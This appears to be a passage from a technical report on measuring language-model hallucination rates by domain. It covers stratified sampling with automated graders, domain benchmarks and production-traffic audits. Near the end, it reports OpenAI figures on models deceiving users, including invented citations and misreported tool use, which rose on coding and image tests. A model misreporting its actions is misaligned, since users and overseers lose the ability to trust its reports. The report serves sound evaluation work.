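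On the preference data, sampling within the existing groups alone gave an MSE 7% to 62% higher than sampling within score bands. For one AttributedQA system, the MSE was almost three times as high. The advantage of the bands disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in the scores.

After stratification by score band, even the best possible linear correction, calculated with all the human grades, would have lowered the MSE by only 1% to 5%. Without score bands, correction had reduced it by about 4% to 38% on the preference data. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands and a weighted average of the human grades. This approach is also easier to explain to a regulator than a fitted correction.

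More elaborate methods can look better than they are if researchers compare them with a weak alternative. Liu and colleagues tested RobustASI, which selects individual answers for human checking. It beat a version of itself that sampled uniformly for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but it beat simple score bands for only four.

### When unequal allocation backfires

Sending more human checks to strata where the grader is uncertain can substantially reduce or increase the estimate's error. When Liu and colleagues used the grader's scores to set these allocations, the MSE was lower than under proportional allocation for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the changes ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase.

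The best result came from a system whose human grades did not vary within any of the five lowest score bands, so checks there were wasted. The worst came from a system whose highest band had scores close to 1, meaning the grader was almost certain the evidence supported the answers, but people disagreed with 23% of them. The rule relied on the grader's confidence, so it cut the checks in that band from 25 to 5. A falsehood audit could fail the same way if a grader confidently accepted invented case citations.

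Making the grader's probabilities more extreme increased the MSE in 26 of 27 tests, while making them more moderate reduced it in 20. A cautious auditor could therefore move the allocation partway back towards proportional, as in the mixed allocations described earlier.

Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the budget on a pilot, which measures human grades directly instead of relying on the grader's confidence. The resulting allocations did worse than score-based ones for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations beat the score-based one for 17 systems, but the nominal 95% intervals then contained the right answer only 88% to 94% of the time, so the auditor's margin of error would be misleading.

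Better estimates for individual systems also didn't guarantee a better ranking. With 100 human grades per system, the wrong system ranked first in 14.2% of trials under score-based allocation, compared with 10.1% under proportional allocation. A customer choosing between models may care more about identifying the best one than about the precision of each rate.

### Modelling the grader's mistakes

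Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often the grader catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. They restrict both rates to a plausible range calculated from human-checked answers. This introduces a small bias but reduces random error.

The stratified version estimates both rates separately in equal-sized bands of the grader's confidence, so these strata are not domains either. Shen and colleagues tested it by estimating how often a model misclassified toxic comments on Jigsaw and how often a model gave unsafe answers on SafeRLHF. The unstratified method reduced the MSE by up to about 9% compared with rival methods. The stratified one reduced it by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when human grades were scarce.

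The method is riskier when falsehoods are rare. The paper's theory implies that, for small errors in the assumed rates, an error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in the catch rate, where p is the falsehood rate. At the invented falsehood rates, this ratio is 4 in law and 99 in casual chat. An auditor using the method on casual chat would therefore need to know the false-alarm rate very accurately.

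### How many human reviews are needed

Kim calculates how many human reviews an auditor needs to reach a given precision. The number depends on R², the share of the variation in human grades that the automated grader's scores predict. Matching the precision of n* human reviews alone takes at least n*(1 − R²) human reviews, however many answers the automated grader checks. If R² is 0.7, an auditor with 2,000 automated grades needs 65 human reviews to match the precision of 200, and adding more automated grades cannot reduce that number below 60.

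Kim then compares reviewing the same share of answers in every stratum with reviewing more where the grader is less reliable. With R² of 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in another, the uneven design needs up to 12.9% fewer human reviews. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is just over 2%. These figures come from a variance formula for two hypothetical strata, not from real data, so they show only what a well-planned design could save.

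When automated grades are plentiful, Kim's formula implies a saving of:

1 − (Σ W_h √(1 − R_h²))² / Σ W_h(1 − R_h²)

The saving reaches 12.9% when 70% of answers are in the stratum with the better grader. It is modest because, as with Neyman allocation, taking the square root shrinks the differences between strata. Kim assumes that human grades vary equally in both strata, but falsehood grades don't. In the invented example, Neyman allocation among the domains would need about 21% fewer checks than proportional allocation, even if the grader were equally good in all five domains.

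The plan also depends on a good estimate of R². If a small pilot makes the grader look too reliable, the auditor will order too few human reviews. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R².

### From the aggregate to a single domain

Most of these savings apply to the aggregate. The next table compares three designs from the theory sections with one that uses the invented grader, which still performs worse in law. Each design uses 1,000 human checks. The design in the last row has only two strata, flagged and unflagged answers.

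| Design (invented example) | Expected legal answers checked | Standard error of aggregate, points | Standard error of law, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains, proportional, no grader | 30 | 0.50 | 7.3 |
| Domains, Neyman, no grader | 85 | 0.45 | 4.3 |
| Domains, floor of 150, no grader | 150 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| Flagged and unflagged answers, Neyman | about 40 | 0.32 | 6.0 |

The grader-based strata give by far the best aggregate estimate. Neyman's rule assigns 198 checks to flagged answers, which make up 4% of traffic but are false about half the time. The estimate for law, however, is much worse with these strata than under Neyman allocation by domain or the floor, even if the auditor knows exactly how many legal answers the grader flagged.

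To estimate the legal rate more precisely, the auditor can keep the floor and use the grader to stratify the legal answers. The gain depends on the grader's R² among legal answers alone, which is about 0.34. With 150 legal checks, splitting them in proportion between flagged and unflagged answers lowers the standard error from 3.3 to 2.6 points, as much as adding about 78 legal checks would. A grader that performed well on casual chat but had an R² of zero in law would save no legal checks.

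Combining domains with many score bands can leave too few checks in each stratum. When Liu and colleagues cut the budget for HelpSteer3 to 100 human grades, four task groups with ten bands each made 40 strata, and 30 got only two grades. With one of the two graders they tested, five bands per group worked better than ten. For 30 legal answers, two bands are probably enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well several methods estimate a model's accuracy along a scale rather than its average accuracy. They used 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, three models, and 50, 100 or 200 human grades at a time. The scales were difficulty, school grade, number of solution steps, and length, so the test didn't cover subjects such as medicine or law. An adapted stratified PPI with five strata had an MSE about 26% higher than that of estimates using human grades alone, and 48% higher with only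 50 grades.

This suggests that savings on the aggregate may not carry over to smaller groups, but the comparison put stratified PPI at a disadvantage. Fisch and colleagues designed it for an overall average, and Zhang and colleagues had to interpolate between strata to get a continuous curve. They also smoothed the correct answer in the same way as the human-only estimate, which favoured that estimate. Zhang and colleagues' own method combined several automated signals and limited each one's influence on the result. Its MSE was about 5.5 times lower than with human grades alone, so an automated grader can help with detailed estimates if the correction is stable.

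An auditor can make the correction more stable by choosing λ before the audit, perhaps from an earlier audit, instead of fitting it to a few legal answers. The estimate remains unbiased because λ doesn't depend on the new grades, and a moderately wrong value raises the standard error only slightly. With 30 legal checks, using 0.5 instead of the best value of 0.72 raises it from 5.9 to 6.1 points.

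## Prepared questions: error rates by domain and within a domain

Many published error rates by domain come from tests whose authors wrote or chose the questions and decided how many each domain would get. A domain's share of the test may therefore be far from its share of real use. A test might take a quarter of its questions from medicine, while medicine makes up only 6% of traffic in the invented example.

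Quotas help with comparing domains. A test can include 250 legal questions, while a proportional sample of 1,000 answers in the invented example contains only 30. However, every result depends on how the questions were chosen.

### Short answers in six domains

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, runs a large test of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. They chose the domains partly for their economic importance, since the six together account for 44% of wages in the United States.

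GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough. Each question has one short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. The tested model has no web access, and its instructions tell it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An automated grader then marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The main score is an index that runs from −100 to 100:

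Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The test also has a hallucination rate, with a different denominator:

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This is the share of wrong answers among only those questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The falsehood rate counts wrong answers among all responses, so the two are related by:

Falsehood rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The next table shows how much the two rates can differ. The first three rows come from Jackson and colleagues, and the last two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a version launched in October 2026. Artificial Analysis published two of the four figures in each row, and the formulas give the other two.

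| Model | Version | Accuracy | Falsehood rate | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 both gave false answers to about 22% of the questions in their versions of the test, but the hallucination rate was 26% for Haiku and 69% for Fable. The rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which was small for Fable. Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly but declined to answer most of the rest.

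A low hallucination rate can therefore come from a model that rarely answers. In September 2026, the lowest rate on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the first version, was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The model must have declined or given a partially correct answer on 99% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The index has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

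The choice of denominator also matters when comparing domains. Suppose a model answers 90% of health questions correctly, gets 8% wrong and declines 2%. Its hallucination rate in health, calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions, is 80%. If it answers 40% of legal questions correctly, gets 30% wrong and declines 30%, its rate in law is 50%. Law looks safer by this measure, although the model is almost four times as likely to give a false answer to a legal question.

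### How the overall scores weight the domains

The index pools all the questions, so each domain counts in proportion to its number of questions. The overall hallucination rate weights each domain by the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and these weights differ between models. This can produce a Simpson's reversal even though every model gets the same questions, as in this invented test with 100 questions in each domain:

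| Model (invented comparison) | Law, wrong among those not correct | Health, wrong among those not correct | Overall hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 80 (75%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 64% |
| B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 36% |

Model A has the lower hallucination rate in both domains but the higher rate overall. This reversal cannot happen with the falsehood rate on a shared set of questions, because its denominator is the same for every model.

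Artificial Analysis colours the results in each domain from green for the best model to red for the worst. The colours help a law firm choose a model, but they don't show whether models make more errors in law than in health, because each domain has its own scale.

The best model varied by domain when the test came out. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A customer who chose a model by the overall index could therefore miss a better one for their field.

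Chance can account for small gaps. If the 6,000 questions were a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of Claude 4.1 Opus's index would be about 1.1 points overall and about 2.6 points in a domain with 1,000 questions. Jackson and colleagues ran the whole set ten times for some models and found almost no change in the index. This shows that the models' answers are stable, but not how much the score would change with different questions.

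Jackson and colleagues made 10% of the test's questions public, using a proportional sample to match the mix of domains and topics in the full set. For version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, so the sample works well for the overall index. But its 600 questions cover 42 topics, an average of about 14 per topic. If a model got 7 of 14 wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate would run from 27% to 73%. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the public set for results by domain or topic.

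The test has also changed as models have improved. The best index rose from 4.8 at launch to 44 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Removing easy questions can also change the domain weights, because domains that models know well are likely to lose more questions.

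Artificial Analysis weights its indices for particular professions differently. According to its Japanese-language guide, *能力指数の方法論*, each ability is weighted by how often it comes up in real work in that field. In the finance and accounting index, business knowledge from AA-Omniscience counts for 30%. This brings the weights for each ability closer to real use, but the mix of questions within that 30% still comes from the test.

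### Long answers in four domains

A short answer leaves little room for the errors people meet in long, confident explanations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations, starting from 250 questions each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. A language model played the user and wrote the follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims.

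Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study by Magesh and colleagues, and another 50 are modelled on California bar exams. The medical questions ask for essay-style answers based on published guidelines. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. This split amounts to two strata within one domain, chosen because models are less likely to have learned about obscure papers.

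An automated grader divides each answer in law, research and medicine into individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the citation is wrong or if the source doesn't support the claim. This is stricter than checking whether the claim is false, since a true claim with the wrong citation also counts as hallucinated.

With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking had hallucination rates of around 30%. Without it, the rate for Opus 4.5 was about 60%. Even with search, models often cited a real and relevant source for details that weren't in it.

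The average across domains is hard to interpret. For coding, the grader judges each response as a whole and looks for invented packages, functions or arguments, so the average mixes a rate per response with rates per claim.

### Invented references in four research fields

A narrower test avoids some of these problems by asking for the same thing in every domain. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields, using prompts with identical sentence structures. He checked 69,557 references against three databases of publications. These rates are per reference:

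| Field | Share of references counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

Naser suggests that models do better in fields that appear more often in their training data. Research on AI is widely available online, while much structural engineering research is in subscription journals. This explanation is plausible, but the audit did not measure any model's training data.

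The rates probably overstate how many references were invented. Naser gave each reference a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3% of these references scored between 65 and 79, and most of those were probably real works cited with small errors.

Naser had another language model search the web for 75 references from each of three score bands. Because the bands don't overlap and their sizes are known, his check works as a small stratified audit:

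| Match score | Share of all references | Not confirmed as real in the check |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 58.3% | 0 of 75 |
| 65 to 79 | 24.4% | 4 of 75 |
| Below 65 | 17.4% | 67 of 75 |

Weighting the results by the size of each band gives an estimate of about 16.8%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The stricter rule gives 41.7% for the same references. A value close to the lower figure suits a reader who wants to know how often a cited work doesn't exist, while the higher figure may suit one who needs every detail of a reference to be right.

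The four rates by field all use the stricter rule, so the gap between fields may partly reflect how often models make small mistakes in real references. The choice of rule affects the order of the models, and it might also affect the order of the fields. When Naser accepted scores of 65 or more, GPT-5-nano fell from second to fifth and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to tenth.

### A test that left out law

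Law is difficult to include in a test because a question may not have a single correct answer that holds in every country. Alansari and Luqman dropped law from their set of Arabic questions because legal systems differ across the Arab region.

The omission makes the grading more consistent, but the overall score doesn't cover law. GPT-5 had a factual hallucination rate of 25.2% on the final set, the lowest of 17 models. If law had made up one-fourteenth of the questions, about the share of an average domain, GPT-5's rate would have been between 23.4%, if no legal answers were wrong, and 30.5%, if all of them were.

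Claude Opus 4 came second with 33.0%, and would have scored between 30.7% and 37.8% if the legal questions had been included. GPT-5 would therefore have stayed ahead even if it had got every legal question wrong and Opus had got every one right. Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 35.8%, could have swapped places. Because the ranking omits legal questions, it is not a sound basis for choosing a model for legal work.

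A test can still include law if each question names the jurisdiction. In AA-Omniscience, for example, a question about which case addressed a point of contract law became a question about a 2020 case in the Privy Council, a British court of appeal. Naming the jurisdiction gives the question one correct answer, but the results then apply mainly to the jurisdictions in the test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all their questions are in English and many of their sources come from English-speaking countries. Real users may also leave out the jurisdiction, and a model that assumes the wrong one can give a false answer. A test that names the jurisdiction in every question doesn't measure these errors.

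### Whether domains keep their order

There is only weak evidence that domains keep the same order of error rates across tests, with medicine always above history, for example. A fixed order would let an auditor use an earlier test to plan how many answers to check in each domain. The evidence is weak partly because the tests cover different domains and partly because the same label can cover very different questions. Health questions in AA-Omniscience require short expert facts, while medical questions in HalluHard require essays on guidelines.

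*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the cleaner comparisons across domains. Experts wrote 1,000 Arabic questions in each of four domains, and a single model, Fanar-1-9B, answered all of them. The experts marked a response as hallucinated if it contained any factual error, even when the main answer was right, and also marked each separate error.

| Domain | Responses with an error | Separate errors per 100 responses |
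|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge | 49.7% | 69 |
| Geography | 47.5% | 81 |
| Science | 46.4% | 53 |
| History | 35.3% | 40 |

With 1,000 responses per domain, each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. History's rate is clearly lower than the rest, but the differences among the other three could easily be due to chance. The order also depends on whether the auditor counts false responses or individual errors. Islamic knowledge has the highest share of responses with an error, but geography has the most errors in total because its false responses contain more errors on average.

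Some of the difference could also come from the graders. One expert in each domain assigned the first labels, so a stricter expert would make that domain look worse. An independent check and a final decision on disputed cases should have reduced this effect, but having each expert also grade some questions from another domain would have measured it.

Error rates seem to differ less between domains when the questions have the same format. The highest domain rate is 1.4 times the lowest in HalluTruthQA-4K and 1.9 times the lowest in Naser's audit. In *HalluScan*, whose question sets differ in format, the highest rate is 37 times the lowest, based on 50 questions per domain.

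The choice of questions can matter more than the domain. Fanar-1-9B made errors on 44.7% of the questions in HalluTruthQA-4K, but its factual hallucination rate on Alansari and Luqman's questions was 79.3%. The second test was more lenient in one respect, because it did not count a response as hallucinated if the main answer was right and only an added detail was wrong. The 35-point gap between the tests is more than twice the gap between the best and worst domains in HalluTruthQA-4K.

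Alansari and Luqman's preference for difficult questions explains part of this. Of the 1,153 questions they tried on 17 models, they kept only the 327 that caused at least three to hallucinate. Screening like this also hides differences between domains. If 5% of questions in one domain and 40% in another are hard for most models, error rates in ordinary use differ greatly between the domains, but a test that keeps only the hard questions may show similar rates in both.

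Differences between models further complicate the order of fields. In Naser's audit, the rates for individual models ran from 11.4% to 56.8%, a range almost twice as wide as that between fields. The rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for the newer GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for the newer Haiku 4.5.

Alansari and Luqman's results also show that models can differ in which kind of question they get wrong more often. Of the 17 models tested, 14 did worse on questions about Arab culture than on questions worded to mislead. Qwen3 235B, for example, had error rates of 77.0% on the culture questions and 53.6% on the misleading ones. The other three did worse on the misleading questions, including the Arabic model Jais, which had error rates of 76.0% on culture and 90.6% on misleading questions. The two kinds of question overlap and are not domains, but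 the results suggest that an order of difficulty shared by most models can have exceptions, even on the same test.

### Variation within a domain

A single rate for a domain is most useful if the questions inside it carry similar risks, but studies of invented references suggest that the risks often differ. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o provided references on mental health. The model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, in which people fixate on imagined or minor flaws in their appearance.

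That gap of about 22 points within mental health is nearly as large as the 23.5-point gap between the best and worst of Naser's four fields. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and checked references differently.

Error rates also depend on how users phrase a request. Naser asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references on the same topics, and reports error rates of 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for seminal work. Both are above his overall rate of 41.7%, so they must describe only some of the references or contain a mistake, which makes the exact size of the gap doubtful. The direction of the gap is more reliable, because all ten models did worse when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 points.

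Whether users ask for references makes an even bigger difference. When Naser put the same topical questions to the models without requesting references, his program found no formal citations in any of the 3,030 responses. In real use, the rate of invented references in structural engineering therefore depends heavily on how often engineers ask for references. An audit could make such requests a separate stratum across all subjects.

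Questions with false premises also occur across subjects. Alansari and Luqman included questions such as when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, though it was never under colonial rule. Every model made errors on questions with false premises or confusing wording, while plain factual questions produced the fewest errors. A medical question with a false premise may have more in common with a similar historical one than with a simple request for a definition.

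Measuring this variation takes many questions. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work with 120 tasks from 24 practice areas, such as drafting memos from a set of case documents. A panel of three language models grades the documents and gives no credit to any that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A client might treat a serious falsehood the same way. But the test averages only five tasks per area, and even if all five documents in an area were free of hallucinations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that area's hallucination rate would be 45%.

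A document can fail either because it omits something or because it contains a false statement, so the score also isn't a falsehood rate. A lawyer might reasonably care about both, but a report on falsehoods should count them separately.

### What expert grading costs

Expert grading can be slow. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students took around 10 hours to check ten responses to research questions, which contained more than 120 claims, because they had to read and understand the cited papers first. At about an hour per response, one grader would need almost four working weeks to check the minimum of 150 legal answers in the invented example, and getting a second opinion on each answer would double the work.

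The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of judgements about whether a reference was right and 92.5% of judgements about whether its content supported the claim. Even careful readers therefore disagreed about content on roughly one claim in 13. That much disagreement matters more in a domain where 1% of claims are unsupported than in one where 30% are, because a few disputed cases could change the 1% rate several-fold.

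Fan and colleagues' automated grader matched the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. An older grader that uses only search snippets matched it on 81.8% of content. Using full text seems to help, but ten responses are too few for a precise comparison. The search calls for all ten responses cost about $0.11, plus the cost of running the model, so automated grading is far cheaper than ten hours of a specialist's time.

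But the students checked only research questions, so the 87.9% agreement doesn't measure how well the grader judges whether a court opinion supports a legal claim.

Short answers are much less work for people to grade, which makes a large test practical, but they also leave out most of the supporting detail in which errors can occur. Alansari and Luqman had people grade the responses of 17 models to 827 questions, about 14,000 responses in all. They told the models to answer briefly, and the average response length ranged from 5 to 25 words across models. Models that wrote longer answers tended to add more false details to otherwise correct answers.

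### From a test to real use

Hallucination rates for the same generation of models can differ greatly between tests. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a set of questions on well-documented topics, even without web search. On Fan and colleagues' own questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of around 30% with web search.

Correcting the domain weights doesn't solve this problem. In the invented example, a test of only requests for case citations would put the legal error rate at 50% instead of 20%. Even if the auditor then gave law its correct 3% of traffic and measured every other domain perfectly, the aggregate rate would be 3.64% instead of 2.74%, and the system would wrongly fail a 3% ceiling.

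The error can also go the other way. A test made up only of legal lookups would give a legal rate of 5% and an aggregate of 2.29%. Adding more questions of the same kind would make either wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. To correct it, the auditor would need to know how often real users ask each kind of legal question, which no prepared test can measure.

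## Real use: how common each domain is and how often answers are wrong

An aggregate falsehood rate depends on how often users ask each kind of question and how often the answers are wrong. Records of real conversations can supply both. Developers hold most of these records, and the public collections that outsiders can study often cover older models and a different mix of users.

### Estimating a domain's share of traffic

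An auditor can estimate the shares by drawing a random sample of queries and having a classifier assign each one to a domain. A classifier can sort thousands of queries cheaply, so chance causes little error. Estimating the shares from N queries adds roughly this much to the variance of the aggregate:

Σ W_h (p_h − P)² / N

The numerator is the variance between strata, which is 0.00136 in the invented example. With 10,000 sorted queries, uncertainty about the shares produces a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.45 points from checking 1,000 answers under Neyman allocation.

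Inconsistent domain definitions can cause a larger error. Suppose a third of the finance queries in the invented example are about tax law. A usage report counts them as law, which gives law 5% of traffic and finance 4%. The audit counts them as finance and finds falsehood rates of 20% in law and 6% in finance. Multiplying the report's shares by the audit's rates gives an aggregate falsehood rate of 3.02% instead of 2.74%, so the system fails a 3% ceiling. The auditor can avoid this by using the same classifier for the shares and the rates.

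Developers also change their categories. OpenAI reported finance and law separately for GPT-5.2 but pooled them with medicine for GPT-5.5 Instant. Traffic shares measured with one scheme would not fit error rates measured with the other.

A study of public chats shows how much a domain's share can depend on which conversations researchers leave out. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains one million conversations from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two user queries and dropped those with redacted names, unsafe content, or very short or long queries. This left about 48,000 conversations, less than 5% of the original. A clustering program sorted these into 45 groups by the similarity of their first queries, and GPT-4o named each group from its most typical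 words.

One group had 2,062 conversations, or 4.3% of the 48,000. Ren and colleagues then dropped the groups that mainly involved writing stories or code, because such answers are hard to grade objectively. That left 25,600 conversations, and the same group made up 8.1% of them. An auditor who applied that figure to all 48,000 would give the group almost twice its proper weight.

Automatic grouping also doesn't separate domains cleanly. The only group whose name mentions law is "Philosophy, Definitions & Legal Concepts", and its typical words include "life", "universe" and "twins" as well as "legal" and "offense". "Cooking, Recipes & Dangerous Content" includes "pizza" and "coffee" alongside "bomb" and "meth". Law's share of traffic therefore can't be measured from these groups, and a single group can mix very different risk levels.

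The mix of topics depends on the product too. Four of the 24 remaining groups are about AI models, chatbots or testing them, probably because many people in 2023 were trying the systems out. A phone app for home use and an assistant built into office software would probably each have a different mix. An auditor should measure the shares on the product being audited, and measure phones and computers separately if people ask different things on them.

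### Counting queries or conversations

A domain's share can also change with the unit of counting. If c_h is a domain's share of conversations and m_h is the average number of queries in one of its conversations, its share of queries is:

W_h = c_h m_h / Σ c_k m_k

Suppose legal conversations in the invented example contain twice as many queries as other conversations, perhaps because users have to explain their situation. Law then makes up 3% of queries but only 1.5% of conversations. An auditor who used 1.5% as law's weight would report an aggregate of about 2.5% instead of 2.74%. Drawing conversations at random, checking one answer from each and taking a simple average leads to the same underestimate.

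The falsehood rate also depends on whether we count query-response pairs or whole conversations. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 31.4% of pairs but in 40.8% of conversations, because each conversation had two responses that could contain one. Longer conversations would widen the gap.

Errors also tend to occur in the same conversation. The published totals imply that both answers were wrong in 88 of the 400 conversations and exactly one was wrong in 75. If errors had been independent, both answers would have been wrong in only about 39. The 800 answers therefore contain about as much information as 510 independent ones, and the standard error of the overall rate is about 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.6. An auditor who samples whole conversations should calculate uncertainty with the conversation as the unit.

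### OpenAI's rates on ordinary traffic

In OpenAI's audit of GPT-5 on production traffic with web browsing, 4.5% of the Thinking version's claims were wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major wrong claim. The main version's rates were 9.6% and 11.6%.

The Thinking version made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about 0.34 wrong ones if the error rate was calculated over all claims pooled together. Between 4.8% and about 34% of its responses could therefore contain at least one wrong claim, depending on how the minor errors were spread across responses. The rate of major errors doesn't show how often minor ones occur.

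GPT-5.2's error rates of below 1% in five domains, described earlier, are probably shares of claims rather than responses, though OpenAI doesn't say which in the text. Aigazine, a technology news site, gives GPT-5.2 Thinking's overall rates as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses with a major error. If the domain rates counted responses, the model would be much more accurate in law, finance and news than it is overall, which would be surprising because OpenAI chose these domains for their reliance on facts. This inference is tentative because the overall figures come from a secondary source.

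Someone who relies on a whole answer can be misled by any wrong claim in it. If an answer contains eight claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the answer has a 7.7% chance of containing a wrong claim. If the legal rate of "below 1%" is per claim, the share of legal answers containing a falsehood could therefore be several times higher.

The figures also don't form a reliable series over time. According to Aigazine, GPT-5 Thinking's rate by claim fell from 4.5% in the earlier audit to 1.1% in the later one, while its rate by response rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Differences in the prompts, the grader, the browsing settings or the model version could explain this, so it is safer to compare models only within the same audit.

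OpenAI used a language model to pick out the prompts in each domain but gives no accuracy for it. Some of its mistakes would matter little. If a share π of the prompts in the legal group really are legal and the group's measured error rate is m, the error rate for the legal prompts is at most m/π, even if the other prompts have no errors. If π were 87%, about the accuracy of the subject classifier in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, a measured rate of 1% would mean a true rate of at most 1.15%.

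Legal prompts that the classifier misses are a bigger problem, as with the misrouted queries described earlier. If the classifier misses 20% of legal prompts, and the error rate on those is 10%, then a measured error rate of 1% on the rest means a true legal error rate of 2.8%.

OpenAI's estimates of how often its models deceived users show why a rate on ordinary traffic needs a breakdown. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations, but also misreporting what tools the model had used. From GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in production traffic but rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on a set of coding tasks that tests for deception. It also rose from 34.3% to 88.8% on a test in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and demanded a strict answer format.

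The special tests don't show how often such situations arise in real use, and OpenAI considers some of the coding failures arguably benign. Still, the model became more reliable on average while getting much worse in particular situations, which the production figure alone would not have shown.

### A different kind of test for health

OpenAI used HealthBench for medicine, which was not among GPT-5.2's five domains. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 conversations with consumers or health professionals, and a grader scores each response against criteria written for that conversation.

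These criteria cover more than factual accuracy, so a response can lose points for handling an emergency badly or for not asking about missing information, even if everything in it is true. GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 63.3% therefore doesn't mean that 36.7% of its health answers were false. The score could help a hospital choose between models, but it can't serve as p_h for medicine in an aggregate falsehood rate.

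A small change in the overall score can also hide a large change in something important. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a HealthBench score of 54.1% for the new model, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. But performance on emergency triage, especially on when to ask for more information before referring someone, fell by 10.1%. The model improved by 4.4% at asking for important missing information and by 4.0% at expressing uncertainty that no further information could resolve. For someone with chest pain, the decline in triage might matter far more than these two improvements.

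Scores from different cards are hard to compare, even for the same model. OpenAI reported a HealthBench score of 47.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025. The score was 55.4% in March 2026 and 51.5% in May, before an adjustment for answer length. OpenAI says it recomputed the May scores with an updated version of the test. A reader comparing scores from different cards could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

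### High-stakes prompts and flagged conversations

After GPT-5.2, OpenAI changed which prompts it used to report hallucinations. The table shows what each choice lets a reader compare.

| Model | Prompts | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative ChatGPT conversations, with five domains picked out | Models on ordinary traffic, and one domain with another |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Medicine, law and finance together; user-flagged conversations | The new model with earlier ones, with and without web access |
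| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Fact-heavy conversations; user-flagged conversations; medicine, law and finance together | The new model with GPT-5.3 Instant on each set |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged conversations | The new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on earlier failures |

OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), reports hallucination results for the model, whose system card has no section on hallucinations. On prompts in higher-stakes domains such as medicine, law and finance, the model's hallucination rate was lower than that of earlier models, by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, the reductions were 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without it.

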